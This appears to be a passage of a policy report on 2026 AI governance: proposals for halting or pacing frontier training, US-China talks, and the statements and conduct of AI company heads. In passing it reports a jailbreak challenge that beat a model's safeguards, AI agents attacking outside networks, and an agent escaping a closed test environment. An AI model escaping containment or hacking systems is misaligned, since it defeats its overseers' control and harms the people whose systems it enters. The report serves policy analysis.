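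| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
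| Safety research and society's preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body specifies the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in safety and preparation is the most accurate condition for ending an agreement, but nobody knows how to define it. A council of experts could judge the overall risk, though governments might disagree with its verdict. A treaty could instead require proof that an AI system meets specified safety rules, a full explanation of how it produces its answers, or success in resisting misuse. In one test Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have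 relaxed its limits too early.

An absence of incidents would be easier to check, but it would be weak evidence about the safety of models more capable than those in use. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately. According to Finke, Scher and colleagues would end the halt only when several conditions were met, including a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. This would guard better against ending the halt too soon, but any state that could block one condition could prolong the halt indefinitely.

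Finke recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the period, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Negotiators could therefore start a halt before they knew what would make development safe, just as the signatories of the 1985 ozone convention agreed to study the problem before they settled binding limits.

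The weakness of this plan is that a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, and the limits would end whether or not development had become safe. Companies that expected this could prepare for it. Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so Finke's agreement would probably need limits on chips or much cheaper monitoring to last that long.

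A state could leave Finke's agreement earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made staying too dangerous. The case Finke describes is an outsider acquiring enough chips to rival the leading members. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

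The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date, but it lets a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", a phrase from nuclear treaties. The state must give up its AI infrastructure during the year's notice, so leaving would not help a country that wanted to respond to an outsider's project by resuming its own. It would have to rely on the other members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary. Finke's shorter notice lets the country defend its position, but it also gives a member that only wants to race a quick and lawful way out.

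Negotiators could instead have the training limit rise slowly by default if the parties failed to agree. Five threefold increases, six months apart, would raise a cap of 10^24 FLOP to more than 10^26 over two years. No single government could then prolong the halt indefinitely or end it immediately. But unless both powers agreed to stop the increases, the limit would keep rising even if safety research had failed.

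## Where the major governments stand

No major government has proposed a cap on training. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has offered to slow its companies. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed at the first meeting that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

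### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. They first did so under Trump in September 2026, during trade negotiations just before the Washington summit. China's Commerce Ministry announced the session and described it as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations makes it easier to bargain over chip exports, but trade officials are not the obvious people to negotiate a limit on training runs.

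After the summit, the Chinese and US governments each published an account. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text beside the Chinese one, and the two are almost the same in substance. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither mentioned slowing AI development.

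The White House and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese wrote "in November". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials kept writing "AI". This wording could cause trouble later, because a treaty banning superintelligence would ban all AI under the White House's usage.

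If agents from an American laboratory attacked Chinese networks, Washington could use the incident channel to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November the governments had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government can also share only what it knows, and a company could hide a failure like the July attack from its own government.

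Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel, described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help with almost any later agreement, because inspectors from both countries would need to accept the same results. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

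### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention agreed guardrails, but reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, which could cover AI.

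Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the rule as covering "major military actions". The first wording would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might only stop AI from starting a war by itself. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the Chinese account does not mention the subject and that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding in 2024, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

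Even the broadest version would restrict how armed forces use AI but leave companies free to build it. Bessent confirmed this when he said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November as planned. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) published an essay in the Chinese magazine Caixin proposing that the dialogue next discuss the duties developers must meet before they release a system. A caption in the essay still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have published a date, a list of participants or a result since. The White House could argue that the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen met its deadline, but they spoke for an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left little time for technical work.

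### Trump's statements

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears of AI. He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). At the summit later that month, he was reluctant to add guardrails, again because of the American lead, but he agreed to the incident channel.

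In November, Trump seemed to move both toward and away from international cooperation on AI. On the 16th, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. On the 19th, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he added that its harmful elements needed to be managed carefully, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also discussed guardrails with Xi that day.

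These positions are partly consistent. A president can reject a global regulator and still want a few rules with one powerful rival, and a telephone line places no burden on American companies. But a guardrail that limited training would reduce the lead that Trump says decides everything, and he has not said whether he would choose the guardrail or the lead. On the evidence so far, he will accept contact with China and perhaps limits on military use, but not a limit on development.

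However, Trump's position has shifted within weeks, and he puts great weight on his relationship with Xi. He told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This might make a sudden agreement possible, but it is a weak basis for a lasting one because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

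### What China wants

Xi told Trump in September that AI "must be kept under human control". He has repeated the idea so often that it is clearly settled policy, but it commits China to very little. Nearly every AI company would say that its models are under human control, and an inspector could not measure a violation. None of China's statements at the three summits contains a limit on computation or capability.

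China's clearest demand is to help write the rules for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). China also presents itself as the leader of open-source AI, which anyone can download. When a reporter asked in mid-November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026).

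Beijing also objects to American chip controls. Xi urges the two countries to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry has been blunter, accusing the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute has asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to the chips needed for frontier work. Negotiators of any treaty would have to answer that question. Chinese officials are unlikely to hand over a list of their chips if they expect the U.S. Commerce Department to use it to find smugglers.

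MIRI's draft would address some of these concerns and worsen others. Unlike American export rules, it would give China the same veto as the United States. But it would cut off chip sales to countries that stayed out of the treaty, and these could include many that China has just promised to help with AI. China would have to explain to them why it and the United States should decide how much AI everyone else may train.

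Parts of the Chinese state show signs of real concern about AI safety. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI's security risks. These would be domestic controls, but building them would give the government some of the laws and staff it would need to enforce a treaty.

### Beijing's replies to Amodei

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. He also wrote that the United States should keep restricting sales of chips and chip-making machines to China, because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Beijing was bound to see these positions as contradictory.

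Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded two days later that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He did not say whether AI development should slow down.

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, had been much harsher the day before. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI industry. The editorial rejected Amodei's remedy but did not deny the danger he described, and it warned that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control" in global AI development. The paper often takes a more aggressive line than Chinese diplomats do, so its editorials are poor evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

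In December Amodei went further than pacing and said that "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" would be worth doing, though he thought one was very unlikely. Mao Ning replied on 8 December, calling for a global framework "based on broad consensus" and an appropriate level of regulation to keep AI from getting out of control, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). She did not accuse Amodei of anything, and she neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

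The second reply was friendlier, but it was a response to a different statement from Amodei. In September he had combined slower development with chip controls, whereas the statement put to Mao included China as a partner. Beijing's policy may not have changed. The simplest way to find out would be for American officials to ask the same question privately and make an offer with it.

### How far China is behind

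Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI depend on what people measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Scher and colleagues estimated about six months in 2025. ABC News reported that by some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones, and often cheaper. The gap is wider in chips. Bessent said China is "probably many years behind" in building its own, although he was defending American policy at the time.

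These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models. Neither government can easily see what the other country's companies have built but not released, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

China's progress may also depend partly on American models. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress would slow once American companies stopped releasing better models, as in Gan's model of a halt.

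A lead of six or seven months is valuable enough for American leaders to protect but too short to give them much time if they stopped alone. A common cap such as MIRI's would also disadvantage the United States more than China, because new models in both countries would have to stay below the same limit. American companies would keep their better existing models but could no longer extend the lead. If both countries slowed by the same proportion instead, the United States would stay ahead, so Washington would probably find pacing easier to accept than a halt, and Beijing might object to it for the same reason.

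How China's leaders view a treaty depends on how they expect the race to go. China would probably lose a race decided by chips, so if they expect one, an equal cap would be very attractive. If they expect Chinese factories to catch up, a treaty that limited chip production would stop them just as their position was improving. Bessent reported that Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they are building their own supply, which suggests Beijing is planning for a long race.

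### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. This is the usual argument for limiting development, but the proposed compact does not include a limit. Independent checks could still be a first step towards one if governments agreed on what should happen when a model failed them.

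The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale or have them withdrawn from the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing the European market would be expensive, so these powers may make companies more careful. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company in California could train a dangerous model, use it only for research, and argue that most of the Act did not apply.

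The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on how to govern it. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, which would restrict how AI is used, and on systems that can copy themselves without human approval, which could restrict development. As 2026 nears its end, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

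| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | One session confirmed, in September | Exchange of views, possibly testing methods | None |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed, but without published rules | Disclosure | None |
| Humans in military decisions | Announced by Bessent, with no published text | Use | None |
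| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported as agreed in Shenzhen | Unknown | Unknown |
| American chip controls | In force, tightened in November | Sales and rental of chips | Slow China's development only |
| EU AI Act | In force | Sale, testing and disclosure | Indirect, through access to the European market |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Oversight, disclosure, checks and use | None as proposed |
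| UN panel and dialogue | Created by the General Assembly | Evidence and discussion | None |
| Red lines | Proposed by campaigners | Forbidden uses and abilities | Possible, depending on the lines |

Of the measures described here, only the US export controls on chips directly restrict the development of frontier models, and they target China rather than American developers.

### What voters say

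Polls suggest that supporting limits would not be an unpopular position for a politician. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Gallup put a more balanced question to about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, asking whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults, paid for by the campaign group ControlAI, 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI.

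The Gallup result is the most informative because the question mentioned a downside. But people who want rules for safety and data security may not want to stop training, which is a much stricter measure. In the same survey, about four in five Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many voters therefore want both caution and a lead, and under a treaty they would have to choose between them. All three polls predate the July attack, which may have increased support for limits.

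### The steps to a binding limit

Both governments would have to do a great deal before a limit on training could take effect.

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump and Xi both decide that they want to limit development | Neither has said so |
| They tell their officials to negotiate limits | The dialogue covers risks, benefits and incidents |
| Officials agree on what to limit and what happens to chip controls | No such talks announced; controls are getting stricter |
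| The two countries count their chips and test inspections together | No shared inventory or joint trial |
| They sign an agreement and make it binding at home | No official draft |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands and other chip-making countries join in | Not part of the dialogue |
| Inspectors start work | No inspectorate |

The first step could take just one meeting, and Trump and Xi expect to see each other again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress is easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that both sides may prefer an easy success. The September summit followed that pattern. It "produced no major breakthroughs" but created working groups that might prevent disputes from escalating, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

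The Democrats won control of Congress in November's midterm elections, so bills to restrict AI may get further from January. Trump could still veto them, and a treaty would need 67 Senate votes, including many from Republicans.

Counting chips and testing inspections will take longest, whatever the politicians decide. Harack and colleagues think it could take up to five years of serious work to be able to verify rules on data centres, and the two governments have not begun that work together. A binding limit with good verification is therefore very unlikely before 2029. A cruder limit, checked by inspectors living beside the largest data centres, could come much sooner if both presidents wanted it.

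Governments have moved quickly after a scare. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline the following June, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It came into force that October. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they had drafts and experts ready. The treaty left out underground tests because the three governments could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. An AI agreement made in similar haste would probably cover only the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and leave smaller clusters and research for later.

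## What the heads of AI companies have said, done and lobbied for

Several heads of AI companies have asked for limits that no major government has offered. Most of these requests are for something weaker than a pause and depend on rivals accepting the same limits, though headlines often describe them as calls for a pause.

### Statements before September 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no action. Elon Musk had gone further in March by signing the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but he founded his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

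Hassabis was more specific at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, he said he thought he would. The condition is so hard to meet that his answer committed Google to nothing, but it put the head of a leading laboratory on record in favour of a universal pause almost a year before Amodei said the same.

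Anthropic's June statement on recursive self-improvement produced the most misleading headline, CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The summary under it accurately explained that a real pause would need several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic had described what a pause would require and said it would expect to join one, but it had not asked anyone to begin. Scientific American reported that the company suggested "a global coordination mechanism", loosely modeled on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and gave few specifics.

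In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace development, and left open whether anyone should slow down.

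Senior figures at rival companies signed the statement, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Some signatories wanted more than the text requested, and others wanted less. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who read "pause" as stepping on the brakes and "pace" as declining to attach a rocket engine to the car. On Eth's reading, AI could keep advancing at its present speed and still satisfy the signatories.

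### Amodei's plan of 12 September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first was for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others. He considers embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down.

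In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competition law is an obstacle because a court could treat an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The third step was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the kinds of agreement Amodei had in mind. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors would be hardest. Amodei argued that slowing from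 "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weaker on verification, because satellites and inspectors could count missile launchers, but there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed Amodei within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). ABC News reported that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier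 AI.

The leaders agreed on a direction, but none of them named a speed, a date or a limit on training. A company could take only the first of Amodei's steps by itself.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

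The text takes up one page and asks each company that trains frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
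4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is how banks and other large companies commonly manage risk, and it would be an improvement at any company that lacked it. The clause about breaking into other systems was timely, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents. But reports under this scheme go no further than the company's own board. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. It sets no limit on compute, capability or pace, so a company could adopt all four layers and train as fast as before.

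The accord also requires less of outside evaluators than Amodei had proposed. An "external auditor or evaluator" could be someone who visits once a year, without the everyday access METR now has at Anthropic. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that laws may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

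### Five principles for a law

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to "block or deter the deployment" of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed that legislation should also let the government block training and use inside a company. This change is important because the July attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

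Anthropic's CEO has named five principles for AI rules, and the company has taken steps by itself (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*; Parekh). The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
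| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block release, training or internal use | Has paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Access roughly like an employee's at every frontier company | Has admitted evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build the next | Waits 14 days |
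| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment above set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

The speed limit is the most original of the five. During the wait, a company could use its new model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make later models more capable. How much this would slow development depends on how often the company finishes a new model. If it finished one every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave 76 days to use each model for that research before the next one was finished. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none, so the research would always use a model at least one behind the company's newest.

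Anthropic's own wait is therefore much weaker than the one it wants Congress to impose. The difference is reasonable because a long wait that binds only Anthropic would mostly help its competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could grow. It could also shrink, since Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

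Amodei described Anthropic's decision to delay the start of pretraining from November to January as a significant concession. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his reasoning that the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart and that Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than a year. The delay may do Anthropic considerable commercial harm and still do little for safety. Lifland's group estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continued.

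Anthropic is also reassigning staff, a less publicised step that may slow the company more. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and other capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. This leaves fewer people for the research that would otherwise continue during the delay. AI agents could make up for some of the loss, but they still depend on experienced people to choose the direction of the research.

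Amodei wrote in the essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could put the public at risk. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also wants Congress to combine slower development at home with tighter controls on selling chips and chip-making machines to China, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation.

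### Amodei on a pause

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons were the threat from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Six days later, on 6 December, he posted on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone. But he wrote "yes, we should do it" about "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He rated the chances as "very low", especially for a lasting pause, but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

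The two statements are close on feasibility, since a politician could reasonably call something "infeasible" when its chances are very low, but they conflict on whether a pause is desirable. Including China removes the first of Amodei's three reasons, but a global pause would still delay the benefits of AI, and it would not change whether he is right that people can build AI safely. By saying "we should do it", he accepted that the time gained would be worth the delay. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work.

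Amodei may have meant only an American or Western pause when he wrote the essay, but he did not limit the sentence to that. The December version is a better source for quoting his position because it is later and more specific. It supports a conditional global pause and opposes a unilateral one.

Amodei says a global pause is worth trying for but does not expect it to happen. In the outcome he considers more realistic, democracies regulate the pace of their own companies, while chip controls, better security and action against distillation slow China enough to make this feasible. China also slows itself somewhat because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, and the two sides agree on incident hotlines and bans on the worst military uses. Only these agreements need China's consent. The plan would leave China with a growing disadvantage in chips, which could make a global pause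 even harder to negotiate.

### OpenAI's limit on capability

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

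Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*_N, its perplexity is

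(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N))^(1/*N*).

A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

A limit on perplexity would account for better training methods, which erode a limit on compute, because they would lower a model's error in predicting text. Engineers also track this error throughout pretraining, so a company could stop a run when it reached the agreed level. But later refinement and better tools can make a model far more useful, or more dangerous, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity might work well as one limit among several, but it could not replace tests of what the finished model does.

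As Constantin points out, the post does not specify where the limit's first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It proposes an agreement among laboratories, whereas Amodei wants a law.

On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said he was not very confident that companies could switch on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people. He said "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" it may go, but did not ask for a pause. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Tom Sanders, 2026), he describes himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who found the need for limits hard to accept.

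### Training and releases since September

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The pause was a more direct restraint than anything in the accord. But on 29 September, the day Brockman signed the accord, Altman presented new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. While he was speaking, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

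The companies kept competing through the autumn. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. METR estimated that Anthropic had meanwhile roughly doubled its pace of improvement, although, of the company heads, Anthropic's argued most strongly for slowing down.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the company's pause in general releases. Anthropic already had the top-ranked public model when the pause began, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company trying to catch up. The pause should reduce misuse and give Chinese developers fewer new answers to copy. Anthropic can still use stronger models in its own research after the 14-day wait, the activity Amodei fears most.

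### Lobbying, elections and state laws

Federal filings for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. The filings list the subjects a company raised but not which side it took, so they show what the companies want from lawmakers less clearly than their speeches do.

In August 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes separate AI rules in each state and favours a single national framework. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. Brockman contributed as an individual. He also co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, which is compatible with backing the fund if he wants strict federal rules in place of state ones. Until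 Congress passes such rules, though, weakening state laws leaves companies with fewer limits.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta had put about $65 million into its own political groups by then, largely to elect state politicians friendly to the industry. Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, although not mainly because of AI.

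AI companies have taken positions on two California safety bills. The first, SB 1047 in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Musk supported it. After it was amended, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

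The main division over chip exports is between Anthropic and Nvidia. Amodei wants tighter controls, while Huang, whose company sells the chips, has called the controls a failure. Altman has doubted that controls on chips alone would work, since China could evade them or build its own factories. All three companies have commercial interests in the matter. Controls protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors and deprive Nvidia of customers, though these interests don't make either company's argument wrong.

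| Company | Position on slowing down | Conduct since September 2026 | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants pacing by law; would join a verifiable global pause | Admitted evaluators; delayed training; paused general releases; waits 14 days before using new models in capability research | Funds a group that favours safeguards; backed SB 53; wants tighter chip controls |
| OpenAI | Wants shared limits on capability | Paused some training in September; released a new flagship in November; promised embedded evaluators | Its president funds a group that opposes separate state rules; wants a federal framework |
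| Google | Hassabis would support a universal pause and backed pacing | Signed the accord | Opposed SB 1047 |
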